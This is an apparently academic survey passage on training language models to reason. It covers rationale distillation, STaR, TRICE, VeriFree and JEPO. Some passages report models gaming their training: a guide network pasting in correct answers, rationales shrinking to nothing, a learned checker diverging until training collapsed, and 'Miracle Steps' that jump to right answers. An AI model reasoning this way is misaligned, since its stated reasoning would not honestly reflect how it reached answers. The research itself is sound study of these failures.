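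For problems that take several steps, rationales can matter far more than answers. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a student with 3 billion parameters scored 57.7% on GSM8K after training on full rationales and 5.2% after training on answers alone. On other tasks, more labels can help more than rationales. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) compared students of 11 teachers with a model trained on a larger set of labels and no rationales. The label-only model beat the best student by about 9 points.

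The answer filter also keeps rationales that reach the right answer by luck, especially on multiple-choice questions. Yet stricter filters have often failed to help. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) compared students trained on all the rationales that passed the answer filter with students trained only on those hand-picked for sound reasoning. Students trained on the full set did 5–11% better, apparently because they had more examples.

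Even basic answer filtering may not be worth doing. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) generated 63,200 solutions to mathematics problems and tried several ways of choosing half of them. Students averaged 41.6 across eight benchmarks when trained on a random half, 40.0 when another language model checked the answers to choose the half, and 41.9 when trained on all the solutions. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), later experiments in the same project found that checking answers helped a student with 32 billion parameters and hurt one with 7 billion. A wrong solution to a hard problem may still contain many useful steps, which could explain why discarding it does not always help.

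Other methods select rationales to suit the student. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) chooses the teacher solution that the student could most easily reproduce. *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the teacher follow a small set of reusable plans, because the teacher's solutions to similar problems otherwise vary widely.

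The most capable model is not necessarily the best teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself had a higher average score. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which trained models to carry out software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the benchmarks but was the worst teacher. A small trial with each candidate teacher is therefore safer than choosing by benchmark scores.

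### Showing the teacher the answer

When a teacher model answers a question incorrectly, a common fix is to give it the correct answer and prompt it for a new rationale. *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026), which predicts whether workers in China will enrol in a pension scheme, kept 88.9% of the teacher's rationales and regenerated the other 11.1% this way. Every rationale in the resulting dataset leads to the correct label, so filtering by answer cannot separate the regenerated rationales from the original ones.

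Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of this fix. The language model Qwen3-8B solved 935 mathematics problems twice, once normally and once with the answer shown and an instruction to reason towards it. Both training sets contained only correct solutions. Training Qwen3-8B further on the first set left its accuracy on a mathematics test at 95.1%, while training it on the second lowered its accuracy to 78.9%. A smaller model scored 85.7% after training on the first set and 78.9% after training on the second.

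When the model was shown the answer, it often stated it early and then justified it, and its students learned to do the same. The instruction that came with the answer did more harm than the answer itself. When Lee and colleagues showed the answer but told the model to derive the solution first, the student reached 90.7% accuracy. They also deleted only the line where the answer first appeared from the solutions that stated it early, which recovered 83% of the accuracy lost by training on those solutions.

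They found no penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, so the fix may not reduce accuracy on a task like predicting pension enrolment. But it can still damage the rationales. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave a teacher model each patient's history and confirmed diagnosis, and the teacher wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". The student model never received the diagnosis at test time, but 33.9% of its outputs still contained the phrase "ground truth is", and 89.1% of those named the wrong disease.

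Deleting these sentences from the training data nearly eliminated the phrase and raised accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%, compared with 15.5% for the teacher. A text search was enough to find the sentences because their wording was regular, but it would miss a rationale that assumed the diagnosis without mentioning it.

### Errors that a correct-answer filter misses

Student models can learn false reasoning without losing accuracy. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on questions about overlapping events, pairing each correct answer with a deliberately wrong rationale. One model answered 63.9% of new questions correctly after this training, 52.9% after training on correct rationales, and 60.3% after training on answers alone. But it identified the relevant time relation in only 20% of its rationales, compared with 47% after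 training on correct ones. On a different set of questions, the same model was more accurate after training on correct rationales, so false ones are not reliably better.

Some errors arise in the student even when the teacher is mostly right. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's answers to medical exam questions. Its accuracy, by majority vote over 64 attempts, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. But the share of its reasoning steps that a judging model marked as factually wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. Two clinical experts who checked 450 steps without knowing their source found an increase of about 13 points. The student seems to have learned to write like an expert without learning the facts it needed to get each claim right.

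An answer filter would not remove these errors, because the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training. Showing the teacher the answer caused part of the increase. The teacher wrote only 4.3% of the training rationales after seeing the answer, but removing them reduced the average increase per question from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a subset of the test.

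Students may also acquire social biases. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models trained on a reasoning teacher's outputs agreed with stereotypes in 10.50% of cases with ordinary prompts, compared with 4.91% for standard instruction-tuned models. The comparison does not separate the teacher's influence from the effect of the training itself.

A student can also become less responsive to the evidence it is given. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, trained a model to answer questions about scientific papers, then edited the papers to support different answers. Training on answer-filtered rationales raised accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 51.4%. But the model also kept its old answer after the edit on 29.6% of the questions it had answered correctly, up from 20.1% before training. Training on answers alone raised this share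 to 23.7%, so the rationales appear to have made the problem worse.

The share was even higher, at 35.8%, when the student wrote its own rationales and learned from the teacher's word probabilities for them. When Xu and colleagues then showed the teacher which passage contained the crucial evidence, the share fell to 14.8% and accuracy on the original papers rose from 52.4% to 60.6%. This required people to mark the evidence in the training papers.

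## Treating the written rationale as a hidden variable

A model can also learn without a teacher, from rationales it writes itself. The rationale is then missing from the training data, and statisticians call such a missing quantity a hidden or latent variable. They train models by averaging over all the values it could have. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to chains of thought. They also explained why STaR, an earlier and simpler method, neglects hard questions.

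### Averaging over every rationale

The probability that a model reaches the correct answer *y* to a question *x* is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z, x)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes the rationale *z*, and the second is the probability that it then gives the correct answer. The sum is the marginal likelihood, which equals the share of attempts that would end in the correct answer. This share can differ greatly from the model's accuracy when it answers without reasoning.

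In one GSM8K question, Samantha's last name has three fewer letters than Bobbie's, and Bobbie's would be twice as long as Jamie's if it lost two letters. Jamie's full name is Jamie Grey. "Grey" has 4 letters, so Bobbie's last name has 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 and Samantha's has 7. Suppose the model can write only the four rationales below. The probabilities are invented, but the last rationale is a real output from a model that Phan and colleagues trained.

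| Rationale | Answer | $p(z \mid x)$ | $p(z \mid x, y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets the two extra letters: 2 × 4 − 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sound: 2 × 4 + 2 − 3 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Takes Jamie's name to have 5 letters: 2 × 5 + 2 − 3 | 9 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Makes both mistakes: 2 × 5 − 3 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The sound rationale and the one with both mistakes reach 7, so *p*(*y* | *x*) is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35.

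Training maximises the logarithm of this number. If each rationale ends by stating its answer, *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training can change only *p*(*z* | *x*). The gradient is then

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_z p(y \mid z, x)\, \nabla p(z \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \sum_z p(z \mid x, y)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid x)$$

The weight *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*) is the posterior, the probability of a rationale among those that reach the correct answer. It is 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86 for the sound rationale and 0.05 / 0.35 = 0.14 for the one with both mistakes. Rationales that end in 5 or 9 have a weight of 0.

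Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each rationale and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. A gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of the sound rationale from 0.30 to 0.52, and that of the rationale with both mistakes from 0.050 to 0.054. The objective reaches its maximum when the model writes only rationales that end in 7, regardless of how often it writes each one.

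Latcinnik and Berant's objective averaged the logarithms instead. With the four rationales above, that average would be minus infinity, because two of them give the correct answer zero probability. The marginal likelihood stays above zero as long as some rationales succeed, so it suits long reasoning that often goes wrong.

In practice, training uses rationales sampled from the posterior. Expectation-maximization, a standard method for hidden variables, alternates between sampling their values and training on the samples. According to *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2025), the main difficulty is choosing a sampling distribution that produces rationales that justify the correct answer.

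### STaR: keep what worked, then retry with a hint

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", used a simple loop:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each training question, with about ten worked examples in its prompt.
2. A filter keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and tries again. If the new rationale reaches that answer, the filter keeps it. The training example leaves out the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
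4. The original model trains on everything the filter kept.
5. The newly trained model returns to step 1, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

Without the hint, the model would learn nothing from questions it could not already answer. The method still needs people to write the ten examples, but not the thousands of rationales in a dataset like e-SNLI.

The table shows accuracy for GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

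| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, with example rationales in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Correct answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR's accuracy came close to the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that answered directly. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without rationales. Zelikman and colleagues reported the best result from each run, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

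Hints helped most where they let the model produce rationales for many questions it had otherwise failed. On GSM8K, they supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions and hardly changed accuracy. On arithmetic, one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model had to learn to add numbers of one length before it made progress on the next.

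Crowd workers also compared rationales for CommonsenseQA questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationale higher than the untrained model's. This is evidence that STaR's rationales are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful. Some of them only restated the question, saying that the answer must have some property and that the chosen option has it, without explaining why. The filter keeps such a rationale whenever the chosen option is correct, and the next round of training uses it.

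### Why hard questions contribute little

Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to maximising the expected number of correct answers. That objective uses *p*(*y* | *x*) itself and not its logarithm, so its gradient is

$$\nabla p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

This multiplies each question's marginal-likelihood gradient by the model's current chance of answering it correctly. A question the model answers correctly 90% of the time has 90 times the weight of one it answers correctly 1% of the time. Phan and colleagues argue that the model may therefore stop learning from questions it cannot yet solve.

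STaR makes the imbalance worse by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so each question yields one rationale per round. If that rationale left out the two extra letters in the question about last names, the question could enter the training set only through the hint, even though 35% of sampled attempts would have succeeded.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same imbalance for other methods that train on correct samples, including reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. The paper calls this bias towards easier questions previously unnoticed, although Phan and colleagues had described it for STaR two years earlier. The table gives the weight on each question's log-likelihood gradient. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, divides rewards by their standard deviation across several attempts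 at a question.

| Chance of a correct answer | Plain 0–1 reward | GRPO | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 35% | 0.35 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 3.00 | 1 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the weights by dividing the summed gradients from correct attempts by the number of correct attempts, rather than by the total number of attempts as in ordinary reinforcement learning. On average, each question's weight is then the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. For a question with a 1% chance of success, that weight is 0.15 with 16 attempts and 0.72 with 128, so more sampling brings training closer to the true marginal likelihood.

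On four mathematics tests and two sizes of the language model Qwen3, this method matched or beat GRPO. When a small model trained on GSM8K, the method improved more slowly at first but overtook GRPO after about 30 passes through the data. GRPO had peaked after about 10. The experiments measured how often the models reached correct answers. Dividing by the number of successes does not separate sound reasoning from reasoning that reaches the correct answer by luck.

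### TRICE: one stored rationale for each question

Phan and colleagues aimed for the marginal likelihood directly. Their method, TRICE, keeps a memory with one rationale for every training question and proceeds as follows:

1. Before training, the model writes a rationale for each question, usually with the correct answer in its prompt, and stores it.
2. At each training step, the current model writes one new rationale for every question in a small batch, this time without the answer.
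3. A new rationale that reaches the correct answer replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays.
4. Training makes the stored rationales more probable, skipping questions for which the model has not yet found a correct one.

Rationales from correct attempts follow the posterior exactly, because discarding the failed attempts leaves the remaining rationales in their original proportions. If the model stayed fixed, the memory for the question about last names would hold the sound rationale about 86% of the time and the one with both mistakes about 14%.

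The memory also removes the bias against hard questions. Replacing a stored rationale takes 1 / *p*(*y* | *x*) attempts on average, which is about 3 for the example and 100 for a question with a 1% chance of success. Until then, the old rationale gets full weight each time its question comes up. But it may come from an earlier version of the model and no longer match the current posterior.

The basic version learns nothing from wrong attempts. A refinement uses them as a control variate, a term that averages zero and cancels some of the noise in a gradient estimate. Averaged over everything the model might write, ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*) is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1. Subtracting a multiple β of this gradient for the new rationale therefore leaves the average update unchanged:

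$$\text{update} = \begin{cases} (1-\beta)\, \nabla \log p(z_{\text{new}} \mid x) & \text{if the new answer is right} \\ \nabla \log p(z_{\text{stored}} \mid x) - \beta\, \nabla \log p(z_{\text{new}} \mid x) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

TRICE estimates β from the share of other questions in the batch whose new rationale reaches the correct answer. If β is 0.9, a correct new rationale changes the model little because its weight is only 0.1. If the new rationale is wrong, the update makes it less probable, with a weight of 0.9, and makes the stored one more probable, with a weight of 1. As accuracy approaches 100%, the noise in the gradient approaches zero. TRICE checks only the answer, so a rationale whose mistakes cancel still counts as correct.

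### Results on BIG-Bench Hard

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, most with 150 training and 100 test questions. They trained a short sequence of vectors placed before each question and left the weights of their language model, PaLM 2-M, unchanged. To start without human rationales, they had the model attempt random training questions and used three attempts that reached the correct answer as examples.

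The last column of the table gives the share of training questions for which the model could write a rationale that reached the correct answer. Phan and colleagues call these rationales valid, but they checked only the final answers.

| Method | Human rationales | Accuracy | Questions with a valid rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no rationale | None | 70.4% | – |
| STaR | None | 62.0% | 91.6% |
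| Four attempts per question, keeping the correct ones | None | 64.6% | – |
| TRICE without the control variate | None | 67.8% | 98.7% |
| TRICE with the control variate | None | 72.8% | 98.8% |
| TRICE with the control variate | Three examples per task | 76.7% | 98.6% |

STaR did worse than training on direct answers, the reverse of the result on CommonsenseQA. Phan and colleagues suspect that it memorised its own rationales, because each task had little data and STaR trains for many steps on a fixed set. By the end, its training loss on whole rationales was below 0.01 for 19 of the 27 tasks. A model that has memorised its rationales will write the same ones in the next round. The comparison used an adaptation of STaR that tuned only the prompt vectors, which may not suit the method as well as full training.

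Without the control variate, TRICE also did worse than direct training. With it, TRICE had an average advantage of 2.4 points, but the results differed widely between tasks. TRICE was more accurate than direct training on 18 tasks, equal on 2 and less accurate on 7. On multi-step arithmetic, where working through the steps ought to help, TRICE scored 2% and direct training scored 49%. With three human examples, TRICE reached 59% on the same task. Apparently, the model could not learn a useful way of writing out the calculation from answer labels alone.

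TRICE's lead over simple filtering also depends on the benchmark. On GSM8K, keeping only the correct attempts out of four scored 77.9%, while TRICE scored 74.7% when started from the model's own examples and 77.7% when started from human ones. The adapted STaR scored 53.5% and had valid rationales for only 80.2% of the training questions. TRICE also beat tuning on human rationales on GSM8K, which a later section examines.

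Phan and colleagues did not formally evaluate the model's reasoning. Some of the examples used to start training were poor. In a task on judging whether arguments are valid, one argument concluded that no friend of one football club was a former fan of another. The model's rationale did not mention the second club, but it ended with the correct verdict, so it became one of the three starting examples.

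### Empty rationales and pasted answers

Waiting for the model to reach the correct answer by chance is slow, so an obvious alternative is to train a second generator that sees the answer. Ideally, this "guide" would learn to write rationales from the posterior. Before settling on TRICE, Phan and colleagues tried an established way of training such a guide, called reweighted wake-sleep. The guide writes several rationales for each question, and each one that reaches the correct answer gets a weight proportional to

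$$\frac{p(z \mid x)}{q(z \mid x, y)}$$

where *q* is the guide's probability for the rationale. Both the guide and the model then train on the rationales in proportion to their weights.

Sometimes the rationales shrank until both networks wrote nothing before the answer. The weight is the product of one factor per token, and most factors are slightly below 1 because the guide tends to write tokens to which it assigns high probability. If every factor were 0.95, a 20-token rationale would have a weight of 0.36 and a 100-token one a weight of 0.006. In theory, rare rationales with very high weights offset this, but a handful of samples seldom includes one. Training therefore favours short rationales, and the networks then write even shorter ones.

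Phan and colleagues could sometimes avoid the shrinkage with careful settings, but then the guide started copying in answers. In one example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The guide's reasoning ended with a loss of $10,000, but it then gave the correct final answer, 70000. The model wrote almost the same reasoning and answered −10000.

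They measured the difference between the guide and the model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In one run, the guide learned to copy the answer rather than reason towards it. It diverged from the model by about 0.61 nats over the whole rationale before the final answer, and by about 42.5 nats at the answer itself.

The weights should have prevented this, since the model assigns extremely low probability to a pasted answer. But training rescales the weights to sum to 1 across the sampled rationales. If every sample ends in a pasted answer, all the weights are similarly tiny, and rescaling removes the penalty.

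Zhou and colleagues later trained a guide with a method that partly avoids both problems. Their guide learns from rationales that the model wrote *without* seeing the answer, weighted by how often each leads to a correct answer, so it has fewer pasted answers to imitate. When they use the guide's rationales to train the model, they replace the product of token ratios with its geometric mean. They did this to reduce noise, but it should also remove the preference for short text, because if every ratio is 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.95 at any length.

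Averaged over five mathematics tests, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.7% when the guide was given the answer and 48.2% when it was not. An answer can therefore be a useful hint if the guide learns from genuine attempts. However, this training also used 17,000 reasoning texts from stronger models. Training on those texts alone gave 51.4%, so the result does not show how well training on answer labels alone would work.

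STaR's hint carries the same risk as showing a teacher the answer. *See, Think, Learn* (2025), which adapts STaR to questions about images, warns of rationales that look correct but keep the flawed reasoning. TRICE limits this risk by using the hint only to fill its memory at the start. On GSM8K, even this limited use slowed training and gave worse results, so Phan and colleagues left the hint out.

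### When training reinforces a lucky mistake

Without a hint, a model can still reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and this is more likely when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts and guesses at random in the rest. Guesses then account for 54% of its correct attempts with two choices, 32% with five, and about 0.2% with a thousand possible numbers. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions produce many poor rationales. Phan and colleagues found correct answers with bad reasoning much less often on GSM8K, where answers are numbers, than on BIG-Bench Hard, which is mostly multiple choice.

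In one of their multiple-choice examples, loquats are the cheapest of three fruits and plums cost less than apples. The trained model wrote that apples cost more than plums "but less than loquat", which contradicts the question. It still chose the correct option, that plums are the second most expensive.

STaR provides the clearest evidence that such rationales harm training. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more correct answers by sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. This produced more correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained without hints at a low temperature. In arithmetic, the written working became meaningless and progress stopped. TRICE also samples fairly randomly, yet it improved accuracy on most tasks. Phan and colleagues suggest that their stronger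 starting model wrote good rationales more often. Similarly, in the example with last names, the sound rationale gets six times the weight of the lucky one because the model is already more likely to write it. If the starting probabilities were reversed, the same objective would mainly reinforce the mistakes.

Stronger models have not eliminated the problem. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a judging model found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote to math problems. Random guessing is unlikely to explain so many. Another model scored each step, and discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the step scores helped only moderately.

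Some of these solutions contain what *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls "Miracle Steps", where a model trained only on final answers jumps to a correct result that does not follow from its earlier working. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) suggests that if every path to the right answer earns the same reward, the easiest strategy is to guess or recall the answer first and then write a justification. The experiments by Yu and colleagues fit this account. Training reduced the reasoning's influence on the answer in 19 of their 40 tasks. That influence rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, perhaps because the model could not solve those tasks without reasoning.

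Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, add a second hidden variable, a true-or-false label for each step. Given a rationale *z*, they search for the labels *v* that maximise

$$p(v \mid x, z)\; p(y \mid x, z, v)$$

The first factor is the language model's judgement of the steps, and the second is the probability of the correct answer given the labels. The search flips one label at a time, keeps every flip that raises the product and occasionally keeps one that lowers it. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems into which Kim and colleagues had inserted errors, the method labelled 91–96% of the steps correctly, depending on the language model. The best alternative for each model, such as asking it directly, reached 54–69%. On GSM8K the advantage was smaller, at 61–75% compared with 57–70%.

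The correct answer helps most in finding mistakes when marking a step as false makes that answer more probable. It helps less with the lucky rationale about last names, whose steps already lead to 7 if they are all taken as true. Marking only one of its two mistakes as false could therefore make the correct answer less probable. To find both mistakes, the method would have to rely mainly on the language model's own judgement of each step.

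## Rewarding a rationale for how likely it makes the correct answer

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train language models to reason. The model writes several rationales for the same question, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the better ones more probable. It applies the REINFORCE idea that Lei and colleagues used for masks in 2016. For *G* rationales with rewards *R*, a common form of the update is

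$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)\,\nabla\log p(z_i\mid x)$$

The bracket is the rationale's credit, the difference between its own reward and the average reward of the others.

### A reward of 1 or 0

The simplest reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with the correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each attempt's credit is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same question. If three of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a credit of 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 and each wrong one gets 0 − 3/7 = −0.43. Every word in an attempt gets the same credit, including any faulty steps in a successful attempt. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

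In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model without using example rationales. It rewarded the model for correct answers and, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The model became much better at mathematics and programming, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages, usually English and Chinese.

The released model, DeepSeek-R1, learned from more than answers. Its developers first trained it on a few thousand readable rationales, which they got partly by prompting models, including R1-Zero, and having people clean up the output. They also rewarded the model for the share of its words in the target language, and this reward slightly lowered accuracy.

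Training on a much smaller amount of a stronger model's reasoning can also help. Yu and colleagues, whose 40-task experiment was described earlier, took eight tasks on which a model's answers hardly depended on its reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on reasoning by the stronger model o3-mini, with the final answers removed. They then measured how often another model gave the same answer when shown only the reasoning as when shown both the reasoning and the question. This share was below 10% without the o3-mini reasoning, about 65% with 64 examples and about 75% with 512. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

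The 0-or-1 reward also needs a reliable checker. Rules can check numbers and short formulas, but not most answers in law or chemistry. A language model trained as a checker is more flexible but easier to fool. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the reward from one such checker diverged from GPT-4o's judgement of the same answers after about 450 training steps. Accuracy then fell and training collapsed, which did not happen with a rule-based checker.

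### VeriFree: the probability of the reference answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriFree, a method that doesn't need a checker. The model writes a rationale and stops before the answer. The program then appends the correct answer from the training data, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to that answer given the rationale.

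Suppose a rationale makes the correct answer 60% likely. A checker gives it a reward of 1 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest, so the reward has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. VeriFree gives it a reward of 0.6 every time. The average reward is the same, and so is the objective if only one string counts as correct. VeriFree therefore removes some noise but keeps the bias towards easy questions that comes from maximising the chance of a correct answer.

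The update, before subtracting the average of the other rewards, also trains the model to write the answer after the rationale:

$$p(y\mid x,z)\left[\nabla\log p(z\mid x)+\nabla\log p(y\mid x,z)\right]$$

The weight on the second term matters when the reasoning and the answer disagree. Zhou and colleagues imagine a rationale that ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.02 after this text, the weight is only 0.02, so training hardly teaches the model to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7. They suggest this is likely an advantage over methods that fix the weight at 1, but their main experiments measure accuracy, not whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

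They trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, each with an answer of fewer than seven tokens. The baseline used a 1.5-billion-parameter checker trained on Gemini 2.0 Flash's judgements. Both benchmarks are multiple-choice tests covering many fields.

| Benchmark | Model size | Before training | Learned checker | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
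| MMLU-Pro | 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| SuperGPQA | 1.7 billion | 17.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| SuperGPQA | 4 billion | 24.7% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| SuperGPQA | 8 billion | 31.0% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

VeriFree matched the learned checker or beat it by up to 1.3 points, without running a second model. Zhou and colleagues found that the average probability of the correct answer rose with MMLU-Pro accuracy during training (correlation 0.82). This is weaker support than it seems, because any two quantities that improve steadily during training will correlate.

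VeriFree scores a rationale against only one wording of the answer, so if the reference is 8/5, a rationale that leads the model to write 1.6 may earn little. Adding equivalent answers to the training data improved results slightly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026), the model instead writes its own answer, and the reward is how likely it would be to produce the reference answer given the one it wrote. An answer close to the reference can then earn partial credit.

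### JEPO: a bound on the log marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood gives every question equal weight, but its logarithm is hard to optimise from samples. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, therefore maximise a lower bound on it. Their method, JEPO, relies on Jensen's inequality:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\left[p(y\mid x,z)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_z\left[\log p(y\mid x,z)\right]$$

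The right-hand side is the objective that Latcinnik and Berant used in 2020. Suppose there are three equally likely rationales, and the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 given the first, 0.6 given the second and 0.05 given the third. The log of the mean probability is −0.66 and the mean of the log probabilities is −1.20, so the bound is too low by 0.54. The bound is exact only if every rationale makes the correct answer equally likely.

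Averaging several probabilities before taking the logarithm tightens the bound. With two random draws from these three rationales, the expected value is −0.88, and it approaches −0.66 as the number of draws grows. JEPO usually draws four rationales. It credits each one with the log of the group's mean probability minus the same quantity computed without that rationale. The table shows the credits for a group made up of the three rationales above. Only the relative sizes within a column matter, because the methods scale their updates differently.

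| Probability of the correct answer | VeriFree | JEPO, one-sample bound | JEPO, group bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 1.65 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | −0.70 | −2.69 | −0.37 |

The one-sample bound gives the middling rationale 63% as much credit as the best one, so it mainly teaches the model to avoid the bad one. The group bound, like VeriFree, separates the best rationale from the middling one more sharply.

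JEPO also trains the model to write the correct answer after its rationales. With the one-sample bound, each rationale has equal weight in this step, including the one about 7 apples. With the group bound, the weights are proportional to the probabilities, at 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03 in the example. These weights always add up to 1, so JEPO still trains the model towards the correct answer at full strength when every rationale in the group is bad, whereas VeriFree would barely change the model. Tang and colleagues found that giving the whole step a large weight worked poorly on short answers, apparently because the model memorised the answer regardless of the reasoning, so they reduced that weight to 0.01 or less for those tasks.

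On MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, Llama 3.1 8B reached about the same test accuracy when trained with JEPO using the group bound as with a rule-based reward. With the 70-billion-parameter version, JEPO reached about 70%, slightly above the rule-based reward. The rule-based reward had an advantage because the same rules graded the test.

The next experiment used about 22,000 problems from the Numina collection, at least 40% of which had answers the rules could not check. JEPO improved more slowly than the rule-based reward when rules graded the test, but finished slightly ahead when a language model also judged the answers the rules had rejected. Using the rule-based reward whenever at least one attempt passed, and JEPO otherwise, did well on both measures.

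### Long answers and vanishing rationales

Using the probability of the correct answer as the reward works poorly when the answer is long. If each word of a 100-word proof has a probability of 0.7, the whole proof has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the reward is close to zero for every rationale. The natural logarithm of that probability is about −36, and it still changes noticeably when a rationale makes some words more likely.

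*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, so an unexpected synonym lowers the reward only slightly. For a three-token answer, raising the first probability from 0.01 to 0.05 while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9 multiplies the product by five, but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained with this reward averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based reward and 49.4% for VeriFree. However, the VeriFree run used different training data, and the gap between RLPR and VeriFree was 0.8 points in a later comparison with matched data and settings. NOVER, another variant, ranks the rationales in each group by how well they predict the reference answer, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

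*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared these rewards directly. The table shows its results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the reference proof, so lower is better. Lengths are in tokens and include formatting.

| Reward | MATH accuracy | Perplexity of proofs | Length of rationales for proofs |
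|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 3.62 | 474 |
| Rule-based, 1 or 0 | 42.7% | – | – |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 3.04 | 9 |
| Direct training on answers, no rationale | 14.4% | 3.04 | 5 |

On short answers, the model learned to reason under every reward, and the choice of reward made little difference. VeriFree did not improve the model's predictions on proofs. The rewards that did also led the model to stop writing rationales, after which it did no better than a model trained directly on the proofs.

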